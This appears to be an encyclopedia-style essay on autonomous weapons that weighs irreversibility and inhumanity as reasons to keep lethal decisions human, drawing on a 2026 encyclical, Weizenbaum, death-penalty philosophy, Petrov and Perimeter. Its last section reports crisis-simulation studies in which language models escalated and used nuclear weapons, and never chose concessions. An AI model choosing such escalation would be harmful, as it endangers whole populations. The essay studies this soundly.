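# Irreversibility and inhumanity as reasons to keep decisions to kill in human hands

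## The argument and the decisions it concerns

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and the ethical debate is older. Much of that debate is about whether a machine can tell a fighter from a civilian, and whether it would make more or fewer mistakes than a soldier. Some people hold that machines should not decide whom to kill in war, even if they would do so more accurately than humans. They argue that the outcome is irreversible, meaning that no later action can restore the earlier state, and that it is inhuman for no person to make the decision.

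### Magnifica Humanitas

Pope Leo XIV gives both reasons in a few lines of *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical (a papal letter on Catholic teaching) that the Vatican published in May 2026. In paragraph 198 he rules out entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. He derives this rule from the nature of moral judgement, which he says is not reducible to calculation because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person. He is answering people who talk of "artificial moral agents" that would tell right from wrong more consistently than a human being.

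Irreversibility appears only in the conclusion of that inference, where it identifies the decisions that people must keep. Leo does not explain why the rule stops at irreversible decisions, since the same reasoning would seem to cover bank loans and school admissions, which also affect persons and call for judgement. The most likely answer is that a person can review a reversible decision afterwards and correct it, whereas once someone is dead, human judgement can only assign blame. The word "otherwise" extends the rule beyond weapons, because it makes killing one instance of a wider class.

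In paragraph 199, which sets criteria for judging military AI, the Vatican text uses irreversibility differently, as a reason in itself against haste. Leo writes that speed and efficiency should never be the "supreme motivating force" behind irreversible decisions in war. An officer who approves a machine's proposed target after five seconds' thought has kept the decision in human hands, as 198 requires, but has still done what 199 warns against. A weapon that ran its calculations for an hour before firing would not be acting in haste, but 198 would still forbid it. In paragraph 200, Leo asks for records that let investigators reconstruct how each decision came about, and for lethal force to stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".

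Leo considers war inhuman even when people make the decisions to kill. He writes of the "intrinsic inhumanity of conflict" and says AI can only make conflict faster and more impersonal. A few paragraphs earlier, he calls just war theory outdated and leaves room only for self-defence in the strictest sense. Inhumanity in the Vatican text is therefore a matter of degree, but the passage gives no way to measure how much more inhuman war becomes when people no longer make those decisions.

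### Weizenbaum's two warnings

The pairing of irreversibility and inhumanity goes back fifty years to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning the user's own words back into questions. Berry recounts in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In the last chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he named two sorts of computer application that people ought to renounce. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, quotes the key words of both. One sort represents "an attack on life itself" or substitutes a machine for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". The other has "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer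 on education, quotes the same warning about side effects and adds Weizenbaum's example, automatic recognition of human speech.

That example shows how much Weizenbaum's meaning of "irreversible" differs from Leo's, since speech recognition does not kill anyone. Weizenbaum worried about technology that a society could not later get rid of. In a passage reproduced on Edge, an online magazine, he describes computers so enmeshed in a structure that removing them would fatally impair the whole, and he warns that introducing them "may constitute an irreversible commitment". This is usually called lock-in, which means that a practice, once adopted, has become too expensive or disruptive to give up. An army that has reorganised itself around autonomous weapons could still abandon them if it accepted enough expense and disruption, whereas no amount of either can reverse a death. Arguments that use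 the two meanings interchangeably wrongly treat lock-in as if it were as certain to be permanent as death.

Weizenbaum did have war in mind. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What computers shouldn’t do*, lists battlefield planning, law cases and psychotherapy among the decisions he wanted to keep from computers. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeats his book's remark that the speech project's chief sponsor saw it as a long step toward "a fully automated battlefield".

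McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had written a hostile review of the book, in which he saw no objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm it did to the patient and to the surgeon. He would not call a therapy a cure if it led patients to regard themselves as mere objects. He accepted that a surgeon needs some psychological distance from the patient in order to cut at all, but thought the surgeon should still hold on somewhere to his perception of the patient as a whole person. The same allowance presumably extends to soldiers, since otherwise every artillery crew would fail the test along with the machines.

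Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, was more sympathetic than McCarthy and made the better criticisms. He pointed out that almost any research interesting enough to be applied in the next century would have side effects that nobody can foresee, and that treating people as anonymous is sometimes right, as when they vote. He also disliked Weizenbaum's suggestion that some refusals need no justification. Weizenbaum had conceded, in a line that Downes quotes, that his judgements had "no moral force except on myself". Such judgements cannot support a rule that binds armies, because anyone who wants to restrict other people's weapons needs premises that a sceptic can examine.

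### The argument in steps

Put as simply as possible, the argument runs:

1. Killing a person is irreversible.
2. It is inhuman for a machine to decide on a killing, because then no person judges the particular attack.
3. Better results, such as fewer wrongful deaths, do not outweigh these two facts.
4. States should therefore restrict delegation, that is, giving a system the decision to use force so that no person judges the particular attack.

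Hardly anyone disputes that death is irreversible, but this alone doesn't count against machines in particular, because a rifleman's bullet kills as finally as a drone's. A defender of the argument has to connect irreversibility to the question of who decides, for instance through the repair suggested above for paragraph 198, and that connection is also open to dispute.

"Inhuman" covers two claims. One, the dignity argument, is that being killed by a machine's decision wrongs the person killed. The other, the conscience argument, is that delegating the decision removes the judgement, mercy and refusal that only people bring to killing. Someone can accept either claim without the other. A philosopher may doubt that being selected by a machine wrongs the person killed, yet still think it a serious loss that nobody could have refused to fire.

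The word "decide" is also somewhat loose. Such a machine detects an object, compares its sensor readings with a stored description of a target, and fires if the match is good enough. People have chosen the description, and usually the area and time, but no person has looked at this particular target and judged that it should be attacked. Weizenbaum wrote, in a passage that *The Limits of Computation* reproduces, that instrumental reason can make decisions, but "there is all the difference between deciding and choosing". His distinction is close to Leo's contrast between calculation and moral judgement.

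Most of the disagreement is over the efficiency objection, which holds that if machines caused fewer wrongful deaths, it would be wrong not to use them. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) quotes an early, blunt version from Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said in 2005 that robots are not afraid, do not forget their orders, and would do a better job than humans. The entry also cites research finding that up to 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. If machines did better, a defender of the numbered argument would have to accept some deaths that machines would have prevented. This is a serious concession, and defenders ought to acknowledge it openly.

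How much weight the two reasons carry depends on what "do not outweigh" means. On an absolute reading, no number of lives saved could justify delegation, and the conclusion is a ban. On a weighted reading, the reasons count for a great deal but saving enough lives would outweigh them, so the conclusion is a restriction that new evidence could lift. Leo's "not permissible" reads as absolute. Weizenbaum, at least in his reply to McCarthy, used the language of cost. He wrote that machine psychotherapy would spread an image of what it is to be human that would be "prohibitively costly to human culture", and a large enough benefit could in principle exceed that cost.

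### Objections of a different kind

Critics of autonomous weapons often add that machines cannot yet obey the law of war, formally called international humanitarian law. This law imposes three duties on anyone planning or carrying out an attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. *Warfare* records a dispute over whether machines can meet these standards, now or ever.

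If engineers produced a weapon that could distinguish and weigh as well as a good officer, this objection would no longer apply, but the numbered argument still would. Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, separated the two when he asked whether machines should decide even if they can. Weizenbaum had earlier drawn a similar line. He saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could attain, and claimed only that it would remain "alien" to human intelligence over a certain range of human affairs. The two arguments overlap somewhat, though, because proportionality requires someone to weigh civilian lives against military gain. A person who agrees with Leo that such weighing is more than calculation will doubt that any machine could ever do it, however well it recognised tanks.

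Worries about proliferation are easier to separate from the argument above. In paragraph 197 Leo cites the Holy See's observation that easily deployed autonomous weapons make war more "feasible", and he wants to prevent a race to build them. These may be good reasons for a treaty. But cheap drones also make war easier, even when a pilot chooses every target. And the argument would still apply to a country that owned a single autonomous weapon and never sold it.

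The responsibility gap, in which a machine kills wrongly and no person can fairly be held responsible, bears more directly on Leo's argument, since personal responsibility is part of what he means by moral judgement. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, and a machine has none. *Warfare* points out, however, that a human operator chose to use the weapon and may be a better candidate for blame, although blaming that person seems unfair if the machine behaved unpredictably. A legislature could make commanders liable by statute, which might close the gap legally without restoring human judgement to the attack.

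### Which weapons, and how much human involvement

The definition at the start of this section is close to the one the US Department of Defense uses. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view and show that it is broad. It does not require artificial intelligence, so purely mechanical devices qualify. It covers missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles and even landmines, some of which armies have used for decades.

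This breadth means that the numbered argument applies to some autonomous weapons more than others. An interceptor that destroys an incoming rocket is autonomous, but it does not choose a person to kill, so neither reason counts much against it. A landmine does kill people, and no one judges the particular case, so defenders of the argument seem committed to condemning mines on the same ground. They can do that, but their objection then applies to a practice much older than AI.

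Narrower definitions also have problems. Britain's Ministry of Defence wrote in 2017 that an autonomous system must be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. It has since softened the wording. Lundgren and Wood suspect the strict version had a political aim. In 2026 the CCW's group of governmental experts agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that largely follows the American one and adds that the system can attack in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think even this is too broad, because a weapon built only to hit equipment can kill when debris falls on a town. The numbered argument needs a definition based on the weapon's intended targets, which neither of these is.

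Writers also sort weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of finding and attacking a target. With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until that person acts. With a person on the loop, the weapon does some of the work by itself, but the person can intervene. With people out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on.

The boundary between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is blurry. *Warfare* gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area. Its commander can switch it off, but the entry still classes it as out of the loop because it both selects and engages its targets. The American definition avoids this problem by counting a weapon as autonomous even when an operator can override it. This suits the present argument better, because the argument depends on whether someone judged the attack, and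 an override does not ensure that if nobody has time to use it.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions that a person must still approve. Because the person is formally in the loop, the ban in paragraph 198 does not obviously apply, but the warning against haste in paragraph 199 does. The value of the approval depends on the person giving it. In 1976, Buchanan drew a usable test from Weizenbaum's book: a competent manager understands the basis for the program's decisions and remains able and willing to override it. An officer who approves a long list of names without knowing how the software compiled it fails the first part of this test.

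The best-documented use of autonomous weapons in current wars is defence against missiles and rockets. *Warfare* says that Israel's Iron Dome locates objects by radar, then uses their direction and speed to determine whether to engage them. It puts the US Navy's Phalanx in the same class and notes that humans are far less able to monitor and react than the machine is. The entry identifies no confirmed case of an AI-guided weapon that picked out and killed a particular person without human approval, but its references stop in 2024, so this is weak evidence about the fighting of 2026. Leo's remark about the growing ease of deployment includes no count of uses either. It has not been established how often software rather than a soldier makes the final selection of a human target. Outsiders will struggle to find out, because a drone under remote control and a drone that chose its own target can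 leave the same wreckage.

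## Why it matters who decides when a death cannot be undone

Death is permanent whether a soldier or a machine does the killing, so anyone who opposes autonomous weapons because death is permanent needs a further premise. Opponents of the death penalty have looked for a similar premise for half a century, because they have to explain why a court that makes mistakes may imprison people but not execute them. Their arguments are easier to apply here once we separate irreversibility from three properties that people often confuse with it.

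### Four properties that come apart

A decision is irreversible when no sequence of available actions leads from the state after it back to the state before it. Which actions are available depends on who is acting, with what tools and how quickly. A surgeon in a nearby hospital may be able to reattach a finger that a medic in a trench cannot. The earlier state only has to be restored in the respects that matter, because nothing ever returns to exactly how it was.

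Choosing those respects involves a value judgement. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore the functional performance of a system. He treats it as a matter of degree, with irreversibility at the far end, and considers how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them and whether anything can substitute for what was lost. This can give an odd result for soldiers, since an army that replaces a dead sergeant with an equally good one has restored its functional performance. Verbruggen allows for this by making substitutability depend on how much weight one gives to strict identity. So the claim that death is irreversible depends partly on the assumption that the person matters, and not only the post, though hardly anyone would reject that assumption.

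An act is irrevocable if nobody can call it back once it has begun, whatever its outcome, so launching a missile that has no abort command is irrevocable even if the missile lands harmlessly in the sea. A harm is impossible to compensate if nothing done for the victim afterwards could make up for it. Calling a harm "very bad" describes only its size, not whether it can be reversed. Burning a postcard is irreversible but hardly matters, while a false alarm of a nuclear attack can terrify a city for half an hour and leave it much as it was.

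| Case | Irreversible? | Irrevocable? | Impossible to compensate? | Very bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bullet kills an innocent person | Yes | Yes, once fired | Disputed | Yes |
| A bullet costs an innocent person a leg | Yes for the leg, partly for walking | Yes, once fired | No, though full compensation is hard | Yes |
| An innocent person serves ten years in prison | Yes for the years already served | No, a court can end the sentence | No, though full compensation is hard | Yes |
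| A missile is in flight and its crew can still abort it | Not yet | Not until the chance to abort has passed | Nothing to compensate yet | Not yet |

A bullet that kills someone and a bullet that destroys someone's leg are equally irrevocable, and both do permanent damage. But the person who lost a leg is alive to receive an artificial one, a pension and an apology. So if killing needs special rules, permanence alone can't be the reason. Firing a missile becomes irrevocable when the crew can no longer abort, although everyone near the target is still alive, and the outcome becomes irreversible only on impact. Anyone who wants the crew to be able to reconsider should care how long they can still abort.

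People also use "irreversible" to mean "so bad that we must not let it happen". Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed how environmental researchers use the word and concluded that it has both descriptive and normative aspects. The two meanings are also easy to confuse when people discuss killing. A large enough benefit can outweigh a very bad outcome, but when a harm cannot be undone, any correction has to come before it.

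### What the death penalty debate adds

Writers on the death penalty mostly call a punishment "irrevocable" when nobody can remedy its mistakes. This sense is closer to "impossible to compensate" than to the one that applies to missiles. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), in which the U.S. Supreme Court overturned death sentences as states then imposed them, Justice Stewart called death "unique in its total irrevocability". Justice Brennan wrote that an exile stripped of citizenship might one day regain "the right to have rights", but a dead person cannot. He added that states had executed people whose convictions were unconstitutional under later rulings that applied retroactively, and that nobody could now give them relief.

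Lawyers shorten this reasoning to "death is different". Stewart expressly left open whether to condemn every execution. Four years later, in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. Three justices wrote that death differs more from life imprisonment than a hundred-year sentence differs from one of a year or two. From this they inferred a greater "need for reliability" in deciding that death is the right punishment in a specific case. In a companion case the Court held that the death penalty for murder is not always unconstitutional. Because death is final, these justices demanded more of how a court reaches a death sentence, but they still allowed courts to impose one.

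The *Woodson* opinion also required courts to consider the offender's character and record, so that they would not sentence people as members of a "faceless, undifferentiated mass". This is probably not a precedent for requiring human judgement on every target, even though a weapon that compares people with a stored description also works by category. A sentencing jury has heard a trial, while a soldier usually knows nothing about an enemy's character, and the law of war lets him shoot an enemy fighter for being one. And if the purpose of looking at each case is reliability, a machine that proved more reliable would serve that purpose better.

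In *Is the Death Penalty Irrevocable?* (1984), the philosopher Michael Davis argued that execution and prison differ less sharply than abolitionists claim. Until the execution, a court can change the sentence. Afterwards, the state can declare the person innocent and compensate the estate. Prison isn't fully reversible either, because nobody can give a released prisoner the life he would have had.

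Benjamin Yost's *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment* (2011) reconstructs the distinction behind Davis's argument before arguing against it. Absolute revocation would restore the punished person to exactly their earlier condition, which no state can do for any serious punishment. Substantial revocation requires only compensation, but the state must either do everything in its power, provided that is more than a trifle, or do enough for the victim to consider the punishment worth it. In a case Yost invents in Davis's favour, the state mistakenly executes a terminally ill father who works two jobs so that his daughter can go to college. It then clears his name and pays her a million dollars, a bargain he might well have accepted.

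Whether the money compensates *him* depends on whether anyone can benefit the dead. The philosophers George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg hold that events after a person's death can make things true of him while he was alive, much as an asteroid that destroyed the earth during the next presidency would make the current president the second-to-last. James Stacey Taylor objects that being harmed is unlike holding a place in a sequence. Yost thinks the dispute rests on conflicting intuitions about harm, and he leaves it open.

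Yost himself argues that compensation isn't enough to revoke a punishment. If a state paid a wrongly convicted woman generously but kept her locked up, nobody would say it had revoked her punishment. The state must also return her ability to direct her life by her own aims. It can do this for a prisoner but not for the dead. Yost accepts that some treatment short of death is also irrevocable, such as isolation or torture that leaves a person unable to direct a life at all. By this test, a wound that leaves someone permanently unconscious is irrevocable, as killing is, but the loss of a leg is not.

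Yost (2023), in *The Impermissibility of Execution*, argues for abolishing the death penalty because an execution cannot be undone. He starts from a principle of remedy, which requires legal institutions to correct their mistakes and compensate the people they wrong. He argues that courts can never rule out a mistake, because even a jury with no particular doubt can't tell a sound case from one in which a detective coerced the confession or a technician tampered with the sample. Yost calls this higher-order uncertainty. By 2022, DNA evidence had exonerated 375 people in the United States, including 21 who had been on death row. Of those exonerees who had been wrongly convicted of murder, more than half had confessed.

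When judges are unsure which sentence is proportionate, Yost wants them to risk one that is too light rather than too heavy. Both errors are unjust, but too heavy a sentence also invades the person's liberty more than the state's purpose requires. On its own, this rule would keep shortening every sentence, for example from ten years to eight, then to six, and eventually to nothing. The possibility of remedy prevents this for prison sentences, because the state can release and compensate someone it has punished too much, which it can't do after an execution. Yost's earlier book, *Against Capital Punishment* (2019), also bases its argument on the conflict between remedy and execution.

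Not much of this transfers to war intact. A court has the offender in custody and can always choose prison. A soldier who holds fire may let the enemy kill somebody else, and that death is irreversible too. A police officer facing an apparent gunman in a shopping centre is in the same position. If she shoots the wrong man, nobody can remedy it, yet few people conclude that the police must never shoot. The preference for a less final option, such as waiting for a clearer view, does transfer where such an option exists. But that preference applies to every fallible decision-maker, including the human judges Yost's own argument is about.

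Davis thought execution and prison differ mainly in how long people have to discover an error and cancel the sentence. He would rewrite the abolitionist argument to say that fallible beings should not, all else equal, use a penalty that makes correction less probable than the alternatives would. This version is more useful here because it compares procedures by their chances of correction, so it can apply to a soldier and a machine whose errors are equally permanent. But the condition "all else equal" leaves room for the efficiency objection, because all else isn't equal if either the soldier or the machine kills fewer people wrongfully.

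### Soldiers kill irreversibly too

The main objection to using irreversibility as an argument against machines is that a soldier's killing is just as irreversible. If a soldier and a machine face the same decision, and a mistake by either would kill the same innocent person, the permanence of that death is no reason to prefer one over the other. It does give whoever decides a strong reason to be careful, as the *Woodson* justices saw, but either a person or a machine might be more careful. If irreversibility by itself disqualified the machine, it would also disqualify the soldier, and the result would be pacifism.

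A defender can still appeal to the likeliest reading of the encyclical's rule, that human judgement has to come before a killing because it can't usefully come after. This is a good argument about timing, but it assumes that a person must judge at some stage. Someone who trusts the machine more than any person will see no need for human review before or after the killing. The reason to require human judgement at all has to come from the other half of the argument, the claim that leaving the decision to a machine is inhuman.

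The objection succeeds for a single attack. It is weaker for a policy of thousands of attacks, because two decision-makers whose mistakes are equally permanent can still differ in how those mistakes cluster and how soon anyone can stop them.

Copies of the same software share their faults. If a target-recognition program mistakes a long-handled farm tool for a rifle, every weapon that runs the program is liable to make the same mistake. Tired or frightened soldiers misjudge in different ways and at different moments, so it is hard to predict one soldier's mistakes from another's. The difference is one of degree, because soldiers share orders, training and intelligence, and a wrong map can send every gun crew's shells into the same hospital. An army could also reduce the risk of shared software faults by buying weapons from suppliers who don't share code.

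Speed makes a fault shared by many machines worse, because a group of them may attack a hundred targets before anyone has looked at the first. This shortens what the Vatican text calls the "moral timeframe for making judgments". Autonomous weapons don't have to be fast, however. A landmine may wait for years, and a commander could cap the number of attacks a system makes in an hour, although a cap would defeat the purpose of a system that intercepts rockets.

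Who decides also affects whether an error is repeated. A soldier who learns that he has shot a civilian may hesitate next time, and his officer can take him off duty. A program with fixed settings will make the same error again until somebody changes it or switches it off. Somebody must first discover the error, which in war can take weeks if the victims lie under rubble in enemy territory. Davis's point about time applies here too, although discovering the error may save only later victims.

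How fast software makes mistakes matters more when the harm is irreversible. If software wrongly froze a thousand bank accounts in a minute, the bank could unfreeze them all once it found the fault. When software has wrongly killed people, finding the fault can only prevent more deaths.

### A thousand decisions with a shared fault

An invented example shows how much this can matter. An army faces 1,000 attack decisions, and each wrong one kills one innocent person. People err 5 percent of the time, independently of each other. A machine normally errs 1 percent of the time, but there is a 3 percent probability that it has a shared fault, in which case it errs 67 percent of the time. (These figures are no guide to how accurate real soldiers or weapons are.)

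| Who decides | Wrongful deaths without the fault (97% likely) | Wrongful deaths with the fault (3% likely) | Expected wrongful deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Machine, no pause | 10 | 670 | about 30 |
| Machine, pause after 100 decisions | 10 | 112 | about 13 |

For the machine without a pause, the expected number of innocent people killed is 0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × 670 = 9.7 + 20.1 = 29.8. Two thirds of those expected deaths come from a fault the machine probably doesn't have. In 97 cases out of 100, the machine would do far better than soldiers, and an army that tried it briefly would most likely be delighted. In the other three cases, it would kill about thirteen times as many innocent people as soldiers would. The soldiers' total would almost always fall between 30 and 70, because independent errors tend to average out.

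Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths should still choose the machine, since 30 is fewer than 50. To prefer people at this stage, one would have to count each death in the disaster as roughly two. There may be grounds for that, since losing 670 people in one district could destroy families and villages in a way that scattered deaths do not. But irreversibility doesn't justify the extra weight, because the ten deaths in the ordinary case are just as irreversible as the 670.

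Now suppose the army stops after 100 decisions and checks the results. A sound machine will have made about one error and a faulty one about 67, so the difference will be obvious without statistics. If the machine is faulty, people take over the remaining 900 decisions and make about 45 errors, for a total of 112. The expected number of errors becomes 0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × 112, or about 13. Pausing after only ten decisions would lower it to about 11.

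The pause also makes the choice depend much less on the 3 percent chance of a fault, the least trustworthy number in the example. Without a pause, the machine is expected to cause fewer deaths than people only if the probability of a fault is below about 6 percent. With the pause, the probability could be as high as 39 percent. Engineers can't estimate with much confidence the probability of a fault they haven't thought of, just as Yost's jurors can't tell which of their confident verdicts depend on a tampered sample.

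All this assumes that the check works. If the machine's software reports its victims as fighters and the army believes it, the pause achieves nothing and the expectation goes back to about 30. A fault may also appear late. If snow triggers it at decision 501, after a single early check has found nothing wrong, about 340 people would die wrongfully, compared with about 92 if the army had paused after every hundred decisions. The army also has to keep training people to take over the remaining attacks, even while the machine seems to be doing better.

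Irreversibility and shared faults together support fairly definite rules: a cap on how many attacks a system may make before someone checks the results, limits on where and how long it may operate, repeated pauses, and trained people ready to replace it. An army may have to accept some military disadvantage from these rules, since an enemy won't stop fighting during the pauses.

Irreversibility does not support requiring a person to decide every shot. In the example, that rule would lead to 50 expected wrongful deaths, against about 13 for the machine with a pause. The 37 additional deaths would be as irreversible as any the machine caused. Someone who still wants a person to make each decision therefore needs a reason other than irreversibility to justify those deaths.

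## Escalation, nuclear launch and delegation that cannot be taken back

The pauses in the last example work only if an army can stop, check its results and put people back in charge. That may be impossible when its systems are fighting an enemy's systems, which won't pause with them, or when it has relied on its systems for so long that it has nobody left to take over. A mistake could then lead to a war, or to a way of fighting wars, that nobody can undo.

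### When automated systems fight each other

Escalation is an increase in the scale or violence of a conflict. Suppose two countries, A and B, patrol the same strait with drones. When one of B's radars locks on to a drone from A, A's software jams the radar. B's software treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires at the drone. A's software then strikes the base that fired. Each rule is defensible on its own, and each country has tested its own software thoroughly, but neither could test it against the other's, which is secret. If each response takes five seconds, the base is bombed fifteen seconds after the radar lock. An officer who needs a minute to make sense of the screen cannot intervene in time.

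According to Vatican News, the Holy See's position paper for the CCW's review conference in November 2026 warns that unforeseen interactions between opposing algorithms could set off a rapid and uncontrollable escalation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no country will reveal what its military AI can really do, so opposing systems will probably first interact in a live confrontation.

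Stock markets have already had a similar accident. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, while automated trading programs sold rapidly to one another. A five-second halt in futures trading at a Chicago exchange helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled trades made at the most absurd prices. In a war, no equivalent authority can halt both armies at once, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

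Some escalation can be reversed. Turkey shot down a Russian bomber in November 2015 and one of the crew died. That death was permanent, but the two governments did not go to war, partly because their leaders had days to decide how to respond. If automated systems had taken the next few steps within a minute, a war might have started before the leaders could settle the crisis.

Irreversibility therefore matters to the choice between people and machines here, unlike in the case of a single attack, because an exchange between two machines can reach the point of no return before anyone knows it has begun. Engineers could write cautious rules that keep a machine from firing when a signal is ambiguous, and a machine following them might be steadier than a frightened crew. But escalation depends on both sides' rules, and each country controls only its own.

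A military can prevent automated escalation without having a person approve every step. Interceptors can destroy incoming rockets at machine speed without striking anything on the other side's territory. The danger is automatic retaliation, so requiring a person to approve every strike on a base or a city would stop the escalation without slowing these defences. The drawback is that the enemy's next salvo could arrive while the person was still deciding.

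### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

Nuclear launch is the extreme case of an irreversible decision to kill. A ballistic missile has no abort command once it has left its silo, and a nuclear exchange following a launch could kill many millions of people.

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he did not trust it, and that ground radar had not confirmed any launch. He also said he had not been sure. Investigators concluded that the satellites had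 mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

No one can establish that Petrov saved the world, though people often say he did. He could not launch missiles himself. His job was to report what the satellites showed, and the General Staff and the political leadership would have had to decide how to respond. When activists honoured Petrov in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no launch decision could have rested on a single source of warning. But Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied both countries' command systems, thought the Soviet system at the time was geared to expect an attack and retaliate quickly. Much of the detail about the incident also comes from Petrov's own recollections years later.

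Petrov doubted the warning system itself, and his judgement drew on facts that its software did not use, such as how a war would probably start. If the satellite computer had been able to order a launch by itself, its error would have been enough to cause one. But a simple automatic rule requiring confirmation by radar would also have prevented a launch that night.

Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles might have failed on another night. In November 1979, a training program running on computers at the North American air defence command displayed a massive Soviet attack, which is what a real first strike should have looked like. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. The two false alarms are good reasons to have independent sensors and to give people the time and authority to doubt what a screen shows. They don't show that a person will always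 do better than a program, because nobody knows what a machine in charge would have done on either night.

### How automatic was Perimeter?

The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear command. Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985 to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. The fullest account is in David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on the system, and on the papers of a Soviet official.

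As Hoffman describes it, the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis, giving permission in advance. A small crew of duty officers in a deep bunker would then watch for a loss of contact with their commanders and for sensor evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If both conditions were met, the crew could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered and rejected a fully automatic version with no crew.

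On this evidence, Perimeter could not start a nuclear war by itself. But the evidence is mostly testimony from people who worked on it, and some Russian accounts describe the system as more automatic than Hoffman does. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Russia has not published the design, so outsiders can't tell how large a role the crew still has.

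Yarynich defended Perimeter by arguing that leaders who know retaliation is certain do not have to launch on an unconfirmed warning and can wait to find out whether it is false. If he was right, partly automating retaliation would give people more time to judge. But the argument depends on the crew and sensors working after an attack, and neither had ever been through one. Moscow also kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter American leaders, even if it could calm Soviet ones.

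### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have had language models (software that generates text from patterns in its training data) play national leaders in invented crises. There is no public evidence that any state has put such a model in charge of nuclear weapons.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and influential experiment on five models, all now old. In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that included trade talks and nuclear strikes. The researchers ran each of three scenarios ten times per model. All five models escalated at the start, often in sudden, unpredictable jumps. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions.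 The figure was about 7 percent for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or behave safely. Its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." The researchers called the work an illustrative proof of concept.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

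At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. The rates for individual models are lower because each total counts a game even if only one side took that step.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
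|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme and the accident rule moved its choice to the top of the scale. Since the column for all-out war includes these accidents, the figures for tactical use may include accidents too.

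GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a time limit. Eight of the available actions were concessions of some kind, but no model ever used one, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes also rarely deterred the opponent, which de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

Payne's 95 percent figure is a share of games, and a game contained about 31 decisions on average, so AI Frontiers is wrong to write that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger" 95 percent of the time. The difference matters when comparing the figure with a later benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, which reports shares of individual answers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put multiple-choice questions about 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to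 eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers, though they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

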